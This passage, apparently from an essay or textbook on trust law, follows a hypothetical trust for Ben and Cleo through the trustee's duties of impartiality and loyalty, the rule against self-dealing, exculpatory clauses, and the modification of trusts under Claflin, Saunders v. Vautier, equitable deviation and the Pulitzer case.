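The duty of impartiality guards against favoritism between beneficiaries. Ben and Cleo both lose if the bank steals, but they disagree about ordinary investments. Suppose bonds would pay 5% a year and never grow, while shares would pay dividends of 2% and grow by 5%. A million dollars in bonds would give Ben $50,000 a year and leave Cleo's remainder the same, while the same amount in shares would give Ben $20,000 and add $50,000 to the fund. The shares earn $20,000 more in total, but under the traditional division between income and capital, Ben would want the bonds.

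The bank must consider both beneficiaries, though not necessarily equally. Sitkoff says a trustee could properly favor the settlor's widow over a distant cousin. He assumes that a settlor who wanted to favor one beneficiary in every case would have said so in the document.

Newer rules make the conflict easier to manage. Under a 1997 model act, a trustee can invest for the highest total return and then adjust how much of it counts as income. The bank could buy the shares and move $30,000 of the growth to Ben. He would then receive the same $50,000 as from the bonds, and Cleo's fund would grow by $20,000. Another solution is a unitrust, which pays Ben a fixed percentage of the fund's value each year. Sitkoff notes that a unitrust gives the trustee less discretion to misuse, but lets the remainder beneficiary take a disproportionate share of the gains from risky investments. The power to adjust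 aligns the beneficiaries' interests somewhat better but gives the trustee more discretion. However, Ben and Cleo can see a $30,000 transfer, whereas they might never notice a bias in the choice of investments.

Trustees also have more specific duties to collect and protect the trust's property, keep it separate from their own, pursue and defend legal claims, keep costs down, and keep proper records.

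To see why separation matters, suppose the bank mixes $10,000 of its own money with $10,000 of Ada's and buys two investments for $10,000 each. One doubles and the other halves. If the bank never recorded which investment belonged to the trust, it can claim afterward that the one that doubled was its own. Labeling each investment when the bank buys it prevents this.

A dishonest trustee might prefer to keep no records, so courts resolve doubts against a trustee whose accounts are inadequate. Good records help Ben and Cleo only if they learn what is in them, so they also rely on the trustee's separate duty to inform beneficiaries.

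### Precise rules and open standards

Sitkoff argues that fiduciary law gets the advantages of both precise rules and open standards by using specific rules for common situations and general duties for everything else. For example, a trustee is bound by a precise rule against mixing trust money with their own, and also by a general duty to act prudently, which a court has to apply to the facts of each case.

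Rules are easy to apply. If the bank mixed the money, Cleo does not have to prove that mixing it was careless. But if there were only a list of rules, a clever trustee could see what was still permitted. If the only rule were that the bank must not buy trust property, the bank could arrange for a friendly company to buy the building and share the profit. The general duty of loyalty allows Ben and Cleo to challenge such a deal.

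Open standards also let a court fill the gaps in Ada's instructions with the terms that she and the bank would have agreed on. The drawback is that neither the bank nor the family can be sure beforehand how the court will rule.

Past court decisions reduce the uncertainty. Sitkoff points out that trustees in different trusts do much the same work, so courts could develop detailed rules for it. Small companies vary more than trusts do, and their owners rely more on agreements they write themselves.

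### Why company directors get more leeway

A company director is much less likely than a trustee to be held liable for a foolish decision. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally defer to directors' ordinary decisions unless there was a conflict of interest or gross negligence. When Sitkoff compared the two fields in 2003, he found many rulings that a trustee had been careless and almost none that managers of publicly traded companies had been.

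His explanation is that shareholders can tolerate risk-taking at each company because they can spread their money over many. A manager's job, skills and savings may all depend on a single company, which makes managers more cautious than shareholders would like. Deferring to managers' decisions encourages them to take worthwhile risks.

In a family trust the positions are reversed, because the bank can usually bear risk better than Ben can. Suppose the bank can choose between a certain $100 and a 60% chance of $200. The gamble is worth $120 on average, so the bank could reasonably take it, but Ben might prefer the certain $100. A strict duty of care pushes the bank toward the choice Ben would make. Trustees must also consider how much risk the particular beneficiaries can bear, so a fund that supports an elderly widow of modest means should be safer than one that is accumulating for a young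 heir to a fortune.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the Delaware Supreme Court treated directors more like trustees. The directors of Trans Union had quickly accepted a merger offer well above the company's share price, and the court held that they had breached their duty of care by not deliberating longer. A statute later effectively reversed the decision. People who trust market prices thought the premium was all the information the directors needed. If Ada had left a family business in trust, the bank would have had no share price to compare with an offer, so the case for making it deliberate would be stronger.

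Sitkoff presents this as only a partial explanation. Its weak point is that a bank's employees may not be able to tolerate risk even if the bank can. The person who manages Ada's account might expect blame for a loss and little reward for a gain. Sitkoff acknowledges that such employees are likely to be cautious but sets the problem aside. If they are already more cautious than Ben, a strict duty will make the problem worse.

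Observers often complain that trustees are too cautious. Sitkoff suggests that the law may deter trustees too much, that settlors may pick cautious trustees, or both. Theory cannot settle which explanation is right, so researchers have to study actual portfolios. In trusts that let the trustee decide how much to pay out, the remedies encourage caution. If the bank pays Ben too little, a court can order it to pay him more from the fund, but if it pays him too much, it may have to replace the excess with its own money.

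### How much must a dishonest trustee pay?

Suppose Ada's fund includes a small building worth $200,000, and the bank secretly buys it for $180,000. The bank gains $20,000 at the family's expense. Suppose also that Ben and Cleo have a 40% chance of discovering the purchase and proving that the price was unfair.

If a court then merely makes the bank return its gain, the bank ends up with nothing 40% of the time and $20,000 the other 60%. Its expected gain is:

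60% × $20,000 = $12,000

So the purchase is profitable on average, even though the bank has to return its whole gain when the family wins. For an improper gain *G*, a chance *p* of having to pay, and a total payment *F*, the expected gain is *G* − *pF*. To deter the purchase, *F* must be at least *G*/*p*, which here is $20,000 ÷ 0.4 = $50,000. When the family wins, the bank must therefore lose another $30,000 on top of returning the $20,000.

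Some of the extra loss can come from outside a court award. A bank might lose future fees, or customers might hear about the case and go elsewhere. Sitkoff sees courts' modern willingness to award punitive damages for the worst breaches as a step toward the right level of deterrence, because a cunning trustee may count on keeping profits secret.

Better detection reduces the payment required. If the family had an 80% chance of success, $25,000 would be enough. But if the trustee only has to return the gain, no detection rate short of 100% removes the expected profit. The trustee's wealth also limits the penalty. An individual trustee with only $30,000 cannot pay $50,000, so deterring that trustee would require a detection rate of at least two-thirds.

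So far the bank's gain has equaled the family's loss, but the two can differ. Suppose the bank pays the full $200,000 for the building and makes $20,000 by combining the site with land it owns next door. The trust has lost nothing compared with selling to anyone else, so ordinary compensation might be zero. Fiduciary law also allows disgorgement, which requires the trustee to hand over its profit even when the beneficiaries have lost nothing.

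Sitkoff argues that disgorgement gives the bank a reason to tell the family about the opportunity before buying. If it does, they can agree on a price that gives each side a share. If it buys secretly, it risks losing the whole $20,000, even though combining the sites created value.

### Why a fair price is no defense

If a trustee buys trust property for itself without authorization, the no-further-inquiry rule lets the beneficiaries undo the sale even if the price was fair. An Ohio court explained in 1875 that judges strike down such transactions "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud."

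The 40% figure could combine an 80% chance that Ben and Cleo discover the purchase with a 50% chance that they can then prove $180,000 was too little. Proof is difficult because the bank has managed the building for years and knows far more about it than they do. The strict rule removes the need for that proof, so the chance that the bank must answer for the purchase rises from 40% to 80%, and the payment needed to deter the bank falls from $50,000 to $25,000.

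The rule also discourages fair purchases, because the sale is voidable, meaning the beneficiaries can cancel it but the trustee cannot. Suppose the bank pays a fair $200,000, and by the time the family finds out, the building is equally likely to be worth $230,000 or $170,000. If the value has risen, they cancel the sale and keep the increase, and if it has fallen, they let the sale stand and the bank bears the loss. If the family is certain to find out, the bank loses $15,000 on average.

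A bank that wants the building can avoid this by getting permission first. Ada could have authorized the purchase in her will, all the beneficiaries could consent after full disclosure, or a court could approve it.

Sitkoff argues that the prohibition on self-dealing does little harm in a family trust because the bank can still invest its own money in almost anything else. Company law usually allows a self-interested transaction if the manager can show that it was fair. Managers' deals with their own companies are more often useful than trustees' deals with their trusts, and shareholders have other protections. Company law was stricter in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which fits Sitkoff's view that strict rules make up for weak markets, though other things changed over the same period.

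### Should the strict rule go?

Langbein wants the law to require a trustee to act in the beneficiaries' *best* interest instead of their *sole* interest. The law would still presume that a conflicted transaction was improper, but the trustee could rebut the presumption by proving that the transaction was prudent and in the beneficiaries' best interest. If the bank had paid $210,000 for a building that nobody else would buy for more than $200,000, Langbein would let the sale stand.

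Langbein argues that the strict rule solved a problem that has largely gone away. English judges developed it in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries in the Court of Chancery, which was very bad at finding facts. Lawyers had to write their questions before hearing any answers and could put them to a witness only once. Witnesses did not testify at a trial, so nobody could cross-examine them. Until 1813 the Lord Chancellor, who had many other duties, was the court's only judge. Langbein calls the result "Bleak House law", after the Dickens novel about an endless Chancery case. Today, lawyers can cross-examine the bank's staff and demand its documents.

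Modern trustees also keep better records. Langbein recognizes that these records will not reveal every irregularity and that amateurs' practices have improved less than professionals'. He also objects to the old rule's logic. He does not see why a court should refuse to examine a transaction that nobody hid just because some trustees may hide their misconduct.

The deterrence calculation suggests an answer. A trustee can be open about a purchase and still conceal what it knows about the property's value. Langbein's rule would reduce this advantage by making the trustee prove its case, but it would not remove it. Suppose that, once the family discovers an unfair purchase, the bank would fail to justify it 75% of the time. With the same $20,000 gain and 80% chance of discovery, the three possible rules compare as follows:

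| Rule | Chance that the bank must pay | Payment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| The family must prove the price unfair | 80% × 50% = 40% | $50,000 |
| The bank must prove the sale was in the family's best interest | 80% × 75% = 60% | About $33,300 |
| No further inquiry | 80% | $25,000 |

Langbein also says that people manage conflicts of interest all the time. A dentist who recommends a $1,000 gold crown will profit from supplying it, but we do not forbid dentists to treat the problems they diagnose. But a suspicious patient can find another dentist, while Ben cannot easily find another trustee. Langbein himself mentions undercover investigations in 1992 that found evidence that Sears auto centers were selling customers unnecessary repairs.

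Langbein's argument from existing exceptions is stronger. Besides the three ways of getting permission, statutes let bank trustees deposit trust money with their own banking divisions and invest it in funds they sponsor. When a trustee seeks advance approval, the court already asks whether the transaction is in the beneficiary's best interest. He thinks courts could ask the same question after the transaction.

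The best-interest standard already applies to powers of attorney. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an agent who acts with care, competence and diligence for the principal's best interest is not liable solely because the agent also benefits. JD Supra's *Sole Interest or Best Interest* argues that this standard waters down fiduciary principles and opposes it for trustees. Ben, however, could not avoid a conflict when he paid Ada's bills, because he was her likely heir, and a ban on conflicts might have disqualified the person she wanted. The bank can avoid a conflict by not buying the building.

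Leslie fears that Langbein's proposal would destroy loyalty as a moral norm. She thinks fiduciary duties work best when trustees regard them as moral obligations as well as legal ones. If the law treats self-dealing as a transaction that a trustee may try to justify, some trustees will test the limits. Uncertainty about those limits would also raise costs for settlors who had nothing to do with the original case. She considers this especially dangerous because market forces do little to discipline trustees.

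Langbein also worries about abuse. According to Advisor Perspectives' *John Langbein Awarded the Frankel Fiduciary Prize* (2019), he gave a talk on how people routinely compromise the core principles of trust law, including loyalty, and what could prevent it. He and Leslie disagree mainly about how well courts can tell good transactions from bad ones and how trustees would respond if courts tried.

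Suppose there are ten conflicted transactions. Eight would gain the beneficiaries $2,500 each, and two would cost them $20,000 each. A fully effective ban would give up $20,000 in gains to prevent $40,000 in losses. Ignoring legal costs, Langbein's rule would do better if it prevented or reversed more than half of those losses. But if this looser rule encouraged trustees to attempt four bad transactions instead of two, the potential losses would be $80,000, and the rule would have to prevent or reverse more than three-quarters of them. Leslie's concern about norms could therefore justify a ban even if modern courts are as capable as Langbein says, but the effect of a looser rule on trustees' behavior is hard to measure.

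Advance approval narrows the disagreement. If a sale would benefit the family by $20,000 and a court application costs $5,000, the bank can apply and the family still gains $15,000. The strict rule does more harm when the benefit is only $3,000, or when a trustee doesn't know that permission is necessary. Amateurs are more likely to make that mistake, which is a reason to relax the rule for them, but their records are also less likely to show what happened. For a professional trustee buying property from the fund, the strict rule still seems better.

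### What the settlor cannot waive

Ada can let the bank buy the building, or tell it to favor Ben over Cleo. But even if she permits self-dealing, the bank must act in good faith and treat the beneficiaries fairly, so it could not cheat them on the price.

In *McNeil v. McNeil*, the trust document said that the trustees' decisions were "not subject to review by any court." The Delaware Supreme Court reviewed them anyway in 2002. It reasoned that a trust without a binding legal obligation is a trust in name only and more like an outright gift to the trustee. The English Court of Appeal had similarly held in *Armitage v. Nurse* that there is no trust if the beneficiaries have no rights they can enforce against the trustees.

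Trust law has a mandatory core of rules that the parties cannot vary, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a trust is just another contract. Easterbrook and Fischel even said that the parties could vary every rule of trust law in advance. Sitkoff says they were wrong and gives two reasons for a mandatory core.

One reason not to enforce a clause that appears to let a trustee act in bad faith is to protect settlors. A well-informed settlor would hardly ever want such a clause, so a settlor who includes one probably did not understand it. A few settlors might have good reasons for it, but Sitkoff thinks they are too few to outweigh the protection for everyone else. He accepts that this is paternalistic.

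The other reason is to make clear to outsiders what kind of arrangement they are dealing with. If the bank could do whatever it liked with Ada's million, the money would in effect belong to the bank, and the bank's creditors could fairly ask why they should not have it. This explains why a trust needs some enforceable duties, but not how many. A trust in which the bank was liable for theft but not for carelessness would still differ from a gift to the bank.

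### Clauses that excuse the trustee

That leaves room for dispute over exculpatory clauses, which excuse a trustee from paying for certain breaches. Suppose a yearly review of Ada's investments costs the bank $3,000, and skipping it creates a 10% chance of having to pay the family $50,000. The bank will do the review, because skipping it would save $3,000 but cost $5,000 on average. If a clause excused negligence, the bank could skip the review and save $3,000 without risking the $50,000 payment.

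Under the Uniform Trust Code, a clause in the trust can excuse a trustee's ordinary negligence, but not bad faith or reckless indifference to the beneficiaries' interests. A trustee who drafted the clause must show that it was fair and that the settlor received an adequate explanation of it. According to the Code's official comment, this requirement is met if the settlor had an independent lawyer, even if the lawyer used the trustee's standard form.

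Leslie thinks this makes it too easy for trustees to escape liability. A bank that has used the same clause hundreds of times probably understands its effect much better than Ada does. Leslie also disputes the common claim that courts routinely enforce broad clauses. In the cases she examined, courts usually read them narrowly. In *McNeil*, the court held that a clause excused ordinary negligence but not a failure to keep the beneficiaries informed or to treat them impartially. A Texas court held that a clause about speculative stocks did not excuse a failure to diversify. She acknowledges that Massachusetts does enforce clauses that excuse negligence.

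Courts were more willing to excuse a trustee who was the settlor's friend or relative, or whose conduct clearly fell within a narrow waiver. Leslie would keep that approach. She would generally enforce permission for a specific transaction, such as the sale of Ada's building to the bank, but she is suspicious of clauses that protect a professional trustee from liability for negligence in general. Ada can understand the sale of one building, but she can hardly foresee every careless thing the bank might do over the next forty years. The unpaid sister in Tritt's example is different because she might refuse to serve without protection, so her brother would have good reason to give it to her.

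The Uniform Trust Code also limits the settlor's own orders by requiring a trust to be for the benefit of its beneficiaries, a rule the settlor cannot override. *Whose Trust is It?* (Gallanis 2010) recommends Langbein's essay *Burn the Rembrandt?*, which defends using this requirement as an outer limit on a settlor's power to direct investments. The essay also answers a critic who feared that such a limit would increase litigation and change how settlors and trustees behave. On this view, a court could ask how Ada's ban on oil companies benefits Ben and Cleo, whereas Sitkoff's formula lets her impose the $10,000 a year it costs them.

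## Who may change the instructions after the settlor has died?

If Ada's order to hold only government bonds turns out to be ruinous, someone needs the power to change it. But any rule that gives someone this power also creates a risk that they will misuse it.

If the bank held the power to change the instructions, it could widen its own discretion, authorize itself to buy the fund's building, and perhaps double its $10,000 fee. If Ben and Cleo held the power, they could divide the money and end Ada's plan. If nobody held it, the bank would have to keep buying bonds even after inflation had halved the purchasing power of Ben's income. Ada could have named a trust protector, someone other than the trustee who could make changes, but most of the law in this area deals with settlors who made no such arrangement.

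Lawmakers worry most about changes that would profit the trustee. Many states let some trustees "decant" a trust, which means moving its property into a new trust with different terms. The Uniform Law Commission (2023) told Kansas legislators that under its model act on decanting, a trustee may not decant to adjust its own pay unless all the beneficiaries consent or a court approves. The act gives trustees extra flexibility when a beneficiary is disabled.

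### The Claflin rule and the trustee's fee

Wilbur Claflin left a share of his estate in trust for his son Adelbert, who was to receive $10,000 at twenty-one, $10,000 at twenty-five and the rest at thirty. Adelbert collected the first payment and sued for everything else before he turned twenty-five. Although nobody else had any interest in the money, Field, writing for the highest court in Massachusetts, ruled against him in *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889).

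Adelbert could sell his interest and his creditors could take it, so the trust only partly protected him. Field replied that a father was entitled to the restrictions he had imposed, even if he could have imposed more. The delay also did some good, since Adelbert was less likely to spend money the trustees held.

The American rule that beneficiaries cannot defeat a settlor's material purpose grew out of this case. A settlor who has died can no longer consent to ending the trust early, and Sitkoff notes that courts readily found a material purpose. In his reading, the rule aligns the trustee with the settlor, because the bank can keep following Ada's plan even if her family objects.

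The rule also protects the bank's job as trustee. Suppose Ben and Cleo want to divide the fund, and Ben will probably live another twenty-five years. At 4% interest, the bank's $10,000 a year over that time is worth about $156,000 today. Ending the trust would save the family that amount, less whatever they then spent on advice. The bank would lose the income, so it has its own reasons to insist that Ada's purposes still matter. Sitkoff concedes that the rule entrenches the trustee and locks in a minimum level of agency costs.

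The Uniform Trust Code weakens the trustee's position. Under the Kansas Judicial Council's annotated text of the code, the beneficiaries can together ask a court to end or change the trust. The trustee may argue against the request but cannot block it just by refusing. The court must still decide whether a material purpose of the trust prevents the change or termination.

It can be hard to tell whether a trust has a material purpose. According to the drafters' comment, courts should not readily infer one. They should look for evidence that the settlor had some particular concern, such as doubt about a beneficiary's judgment, and a trust that only divides benefits among several people may not show that. Ada's will gives Ben the income and Cleo the remainder without explaining why, so a court might find no material purpose in it. But in 1987 the Vermont Supreme Court refused to end a trust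 early because that would have defeated the settlor's intention to assure the beneficiaries a lifelong income. A court that followed this reasoning would not end Ada's trust early either.

The Code's drafters thought that lawyers often add spendthrift clauses routinely, so they provided that a court should *not* presume such a clause to be a material purpose. The Kansas committee deleted the word "not", which reversed the rule and brought it into line with a Kansas decision. A settlor who signed a standard form would therefore get more protection in Kansas than under the original Code, even if she never read the clause.

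### When the trustee and the family agree

Traditionally, the trustee and all the beneficiaries could often end a trust together even when the beneficiaries could not end it alone. The bank's refusal therefore protected Ada only while the bank was unwilling to sell its consent.

If $3,000 of the yearly fee is profit, that profit is worth about $47,000 over the same twenty-five years. If Ben and Cleo offered the bank $80,000 to cooperate, the bank would be better off by $33,000 and the family by $76,000. A trustee who profits from its position normally breaches the duty of loyalty, but here the people who could complain are the ones offering the payment.

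A court can refuse to end a trust even if the trustee agrees to it. In *Young v. Snow*, an 1897 opinion reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Massachusetts court followed *Claflin* and declined to end a twenty-year trust, although the trustee had given a qualified assent. However, the bank and the family may not need to ask a court.

In *The Intention of the Settlor Under the Uniform Trust Code*, Newman (2005) calls the Code's material-purpose limit on private agreements largely illusory. The Code lets the people interested in a trust make a binding agreement without going to court, provided that it does not violate a material purpose of the trust. But a beneficiary who knowingly consents to a breach cannot hold the trustee liable for it, and this rule has no exception for material purposes. If every beneficiary knowingly consents, the trustee can therefore do what the limit forbids without being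 liable to them. Newman adds that this way around the settlor's wishes existed before the Code.

The American Law Institute's current restatement offers some protection because a trustee may remain liable even to a beneficiary who consented, if the trustee acted against a material purpose and did not act reasonably and in good faith.

Newman also points out that Ada could have protected her instructions by providing that a beneficiary's consent would not excuse a material breach. Such a clause would deter the bank from giving Ben his share of the fund, because he could take it and then sue the bank for the breach.

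### The English choice of principal

In England, where adult beneficiaries can end a trust together, Ben and Cleo would not have to buy the bank's cooperation. The leading case is *Saunders v. Vautier* (1841). The English judges held that an order to withhold property from its adult owner was inconsistent with having given it to them. Field, who declined to follow the English decisions, noted that the judges had not claimed that testators wanted early payment.

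An English settlor could avoid the rule in *Saunders* by leaving something to a person who could not yet consent, such as an unborn grandchild. The Variation of Trusts Act 1958 largely prevented this by letting a court consent for such people. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Interactive key cases* describes the Act as a direct response to a decision that had limited the courts' own power to vary trusts to emergencies and genuine disputes over entitlements.

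Under the 1958 Act, an English judge stands in for a missing beneficiary, so the judge mainly asks whether the change would benefit that person. The settlor's wishes matter only as far as they affect that beneficiary's interest. In one case, a court approved a change on behalf of unborn children despite evidence that the settlor had intended something different for the adults.

*In Re Remnant* (1970) concerned a will under which a beneficiary could forfeit a share depending on whether they practiced Roman Catholicism. Pennycuick J accepted that deleting the clause would defeat the testator's strongly held wish. He called this a "serious but by no means a conclusive consideration" and approved the deletion because it benefited everyone concerned. He might well have approved deleting Max Feinberg's marriage clause on the same reasoning.

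English judges sometimes hold a family to the settlor's plan. In *In re Steed* (1960), the testator feared that a woman would let someone else have her money if she received it outright, and the trustees shared his fear. Lord Evershed gave weight to the testator's plan to provide for her throughout her life. A family's agreement does not guarantee approval either. Law Journals' *Collins v Collins* (2016) describes a mediated settlement that would have kept one-third of an insurance policy's proceeds in trust for a young beneficiary until she turned twenty-three or graduated. The judge declined to approve it as drafted.

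Because English law treats the beneficiaries as the principal, it mostly does not count departures from the settlor's wishes as a loss. But even if Ada was right that Ben could not be trusted with a large sum, nobody can enforce her wishes once he and Cleo agree to divide the fund.

### Equitable deviation

Field remarked in *Claflin* that nothing had happened that the father had not anticipated. Equitable deviation, under section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code, lets a court change a trust's terms because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, if the change will further the trust's purposes. The court must follow the settlor's probable intention as far as practicable. It can change who receives the money as well as how the trustee manages it. Massachusetts, where Adelbert lost his case, now has the same rule in *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 412*.

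Sitkoff describes this as substituted judgment, in which the judge tries to decide as the settlor would have. The family can get what it wants only if Ada would probably have wanted it too, which keeps her as the primary principal.

Suppose that five years after Ada's death an accident leaves Cleo unable to work, while Ben's business makes him rich. The fund earns $40,000 a year, and under Ada's terms Ben gets all of it. In a very similar example, Sitkoff supposes that the settlor would have wanted to favor the injured beneficiary. A court might therefore send $30,000 a year to Cleo while Ben is alive.

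Cleo might also need a change that costs Ben nothing. When he dies, she will receive the whole fund outright, which could disqualify her from public assistance. A court could instead order the trustee to keep the money in a trust designed to preserve her eligibility.

Courts have disagreed about such changes. In *In re Stuchell* (1990), an Oregon court refused a modification meant to preserve a disabled beneficiary's public assistance, because its only purpose was to make the trust more advantageous to the beneficiaries. LexPlug's *In re Riddell* summarizes a 2007 Washington State case about a trust that would pay two grandchildren outright once they reached thirty-five. After the grandparents set it up, their granddaughter developed serious mental illness. The court ruled that judges may change even how the money is distributed if, because of unanticipated circumstances, the change would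 further the trust's primary purposes.

The Washington approach fits substituted judgment better. A change that helps beneficiaries can also be what the settlor would have chosen. Some settlors might object to relying on public funds, but most people who leave money to a grandchild would probably not want it merely to replace public help she would otherwise have received.

Courts should be more careful when a beneficiary can create the need. Sitkoff notes in passing that a rigid trust may help with the Samaritan's dilemma, in which someone who expects a rescue takes less care. If Ben knew that a court would give him capital whenever he ran up debts, he would have less reason to avoid debt. Paying Cleo more after an accident raises this problem much less, since few people would choose a disabling injury to get a larger income.

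### The sale of Pulitzer's newspaper

Joseph Pulitzer died in 1911, leaving his shares in the publisher of the New York *World* in trust. He denied his trustees any power to sell them "under any circumstances whatever". He also told his sons and descendants to preserve the newspaper, which he said he had run as a public institution "from motives higher than mere gain".

The company lost about $1.7 million in 1930, even after counting its other income, and it expected its newspapers to lose $2.5 million in 1931. Its reserves would pay for no more than three months of publishing. The trustees asked a New York court for permission to sell.

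Foley held in *In re the Estate of Pulitzer* (1931) that a court could read a power of sale into a will in an emergency, even if the will prohibited a sale. He decided that Pulitzer's "dominant purpose" must have been to provide a fair income for his children and leave the capital intact for later generations. He reasoned that a man of such business ability could not have meant the newspapers to continue out of "mere vanity" until they destroyed the fund.

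This is a questionable reading of a man who wrote that he had sacrificed his health and strength to the paper. But Foley did not need to decide whether Pulitzer cared more about the money or the *World*, because a sale served either purpose at least as well as a ban on selling. With three months of reserves left, a ban would probably have cost the family most of the fund without keeping the newspaper alive. The case would have been much harder if the trust had owned enough other property to cover twenty more years of losses. A judge would then have had to decide how much of the family's money Pulitzer would have spent on the paper.

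Pulitzer's wishes could still have affected the choice of buyer. A group of veteran employees had made an offer, and he might have accepted less money from people he thought would keep up his standards. But if his dominant purpose was income, the trustees had little reason to accept a lower price.

New York courts still rely on the decision. *Matter of Smathers* (2008) cites it in a case where the petitioner wanted to complete a sale that a will expressly prohibited. The opinion treats the testator's intent as paramount and allows deviation from the document only in unforeseen circumstances where following it would defeat or substantially impair the trust's purpose.

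### Who asks, who decides and who is heard

The trustees in *Pulitzer* were the settlor's three sons. They received income from the trust and personally owned the company's remaining shares, so they stood to gain from a good sale and lose from a bad one. They still needed the court's permission to sell.

Fifteen living people stood to receive the capital later, and fourteen of them were children. Two special guardians represented the children, because their interests might conflict. The sons knew the newspaper business far better than Foley did, and he would see mostly the evidence they chose to bring. The guardians could challenge that evidence for the children, who were too young to object themselves.

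Foley authorized a sale but refused to approve the contract the company had negotiated. His court had no jurisdiction over the internal affairs of a company with other shareholders. He also feared that company officers would use judges' approval to escape responsibility for their own decisions. The sons could therefore sell, but they remained answerable as trustees for selling prudently. If Foley had approved the price, the beneficiaries would have found it much harder to complain later that it was too low.

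Different routes to changing a trust divide this control in different ways:

| Route | Who must agree | Who checks the change |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries' request under the Uniform Trust Code | Normally all the beneficiaries | A court, which looks for a material purpose |
| Equitable deviation | Nobody | A court, which looks for the settlor's probable intention |
| English variation | The adult beneficiaries | A court, which consents for those who cannot |
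| Private consent to a breach | The trustee and all the beneficiaries | Nobody |

Under the Code, either the trustee or a beneficiary may petition for equitable deviation, but the bank has no duty to do so. If Cleo's accident left her unable to petition, the bank could go on paying Ben and collecting its fee. Justia's *2021 Nebraska Revised Statutes* (2021) includes a note on a stricter 2019 decision, which held that a Nebraska trustee has a duty to petition if it knows, or should know, of unanticipated circumstances that justify a change. This seems the better rule for a professional trustee, who will often be the first to notice that the terms no longer work.

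Oregon lets a trustee end a trust when circumstances have changed unexpectedly, under a provision reproduced in PocketLaw's *UTC 412. Modifications or termination because of unanticipated circumstances*. Ending the trust must not be inconsistent with its material purposes, and the beneficiaries who are currently entitled or next in line must consent. The trustee cannot be a beneficiary or owe any beneficiary a duty of support. This is less risky than letting trustees amend their own powers, because a professional trustee who ends a trust gives up the fees from it.

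A rule that requires everyone's consent must provide for people who cannot give it. Under the Code, a parent can usually consent for a minor or unborn child, and one beneficiary can sometimes consent for another who has substantially the same interest. Neither can do so if there is a conflict of interest. If Cleo were a child and Ben her father, he could not consent on her behalf to a division that gave him capital she would otherwise inherit. A court could appoint a representative for her instead.

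Letting one person consent for another has two weak points. First, the drafters expected that one beneficiary could rarely consent for another to end a trust, but could routinely do so to give the trustee more powers. An independent check would be especially useful in the second case, because the trustee might want those powers for itself. Second, an appointed representative may consider the general benefit to living members of the family, so a representative for an unborn grandchild could accept some loss to the grandchild because the change would help everyone else.

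### How can a judge know what the settlor would have wanted?

Courts can use reformation to correct a trust document that fails to record what the settlor meant at the time. The evidence then concerns something that happened. For example, Ada's lawyer may remember that she said "half" before a typist wrote "a third". Equitable deviation is different because Ada never considered what should happen if Cleo had an accident, so the judge has to decide what she would have wanted.

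A judge may be able to infer what Ada would have wanted from the will itself, letters, earlier wills, her lawyer's notes and the way she treated her family. If she had paid for another relative's care after an injury, a judge could be fairly confident that she would have helped Cleo. But most of the people who can testify about her are likely to be relatives who may gain or lose from the result. In *Pulitzer*, Foley relied partly on the testator's reputation for good business sense. Foley also assumed that Pulitzer knew judges could imply a power of sale in an emergency, although Pulitzer had tried to rule out a sale in any circumstances.

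Without evidence about the individual settlor, a judge has to rely on what most settlors would want. Suppose 80 of every 100 people in Ada's position would redirect income to an injured grandchild. A judge who grants every such petition will be right 80 times, rather than the 20 times that refusing them all would achieve. This is a good reason to grant the petitions, but it is evidence about settlors in general, and we learn very little from it about Ada.

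The judge is then acting much like lawmakers who choose a default rule, except that people can opt out of a default. Under the Code, a settlor cannot remove the court's power to modify the trust. Newman reports that Langbein, who served on the drafting committee, classes this power among the rules that defeat the settlor's intent. That description seems too strong for equitable deviation, because a judge could treat a clause forbidding all changes as evidence of Ada's probable intention. If she had explained that she wanted Ben to have the income even if Cleo became disabled, the accident would not be an unanticipated circumstance.

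The description fits another part of section 412 better. A court may change terms about how the trustee manages the trust if following them would be impracticable or wasteful, even if the settlor anticipated the problem. The drafters explain that owners can no longer be capricious with their property once they put it in trust for other people. The American Law Institute's restatement goes further by letting beneficiaries end a trust if their reasons for doing so outweigh a material purpose that the trust still serves. A judge who weighs Ada's purpose against her family's reasons is no longer deciding as Ada would have, unless she would have wanted the judge to weigh them.

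Sitkoff's claim that liberal modification still serves the settlor is only partly convincing. It is most convincing when almost all settlors would agree to the change, as they probably would if a new law created an unnecessary tax bill. Even then, he allows that a settlor may have deliberately accepted higher taxes to keep more control. The claim is weaker when a judge has to rank the settlor's purposes or take money from one beneficiary to give to another.

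Much depends on how broadly the judge describes the purpose, as Tritt feared. If the judge decides that Ada simply wanted to benefit her family, almost any change that Ben and Cleo agreed on would further her purpose, and American law would come close to the English rule. A judge should describe the purpose no more broadly than the evidence about that settlor supports, and should change no more of the plan than the unexpected event requires.

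We could also look at whether judges ever impose changes that beneficiaries dislike. Suppose Ben started gambling heavily after Ada died. She might well have wanted the bank to pay his bills directly instead of giving him cash, and a court can order this without his consent. We would expect judges who were following settlors' wishes to tighten trusts in some cases like this. It would be some evidence that they were putting beneficiaries first if they only loosened trusts, but it would not be conclusive, because judges rule only on the petitions they receive, and beneficiaries seldom have a reason to ask for stricter terms.

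## Who can sue or replace a trustee?

Courts do not patrol family trusts. If Ada's bank sells the fund's building too cheaply, a judge will hear of it only if somebody complains, and the judge will listen only if that person has standing, the legal right to bring the complaint. (Charitable trusts have different rules, because they have no particular beneficiaries to complain.)

Traditionally the right to sue for mismanagement belongs to the beneficiaries, and Ada, as settlor, would not have it even if she were alive. Judges regarded the creation of an irrevocable trust as a transfer of property that left the settlor with no legal interest to protect. Sitkoff adds the economic argument that Ben and Cleo bear the losses and much of the cost of a lawsuit, so they have reason to sue only when it is worth the money. A person with no stake in the fund might sue over minor losses or ignore large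 ones.

### When is it worth suing alone?

A beneficiary who wins usually does not get the money directly. The trustee pays it back into the fund, where it benefits everyone with an interest, including those who did nothing. Suppose the bank's carelessness has cost the fund $100,000, and a lawsuit is certain to succeed but will cost whoever brings it $30,000. If *n* beneficiaries share the fund equally, it pays one of them to sue alone only when:

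$100,000 ÷ *n* > $30,000

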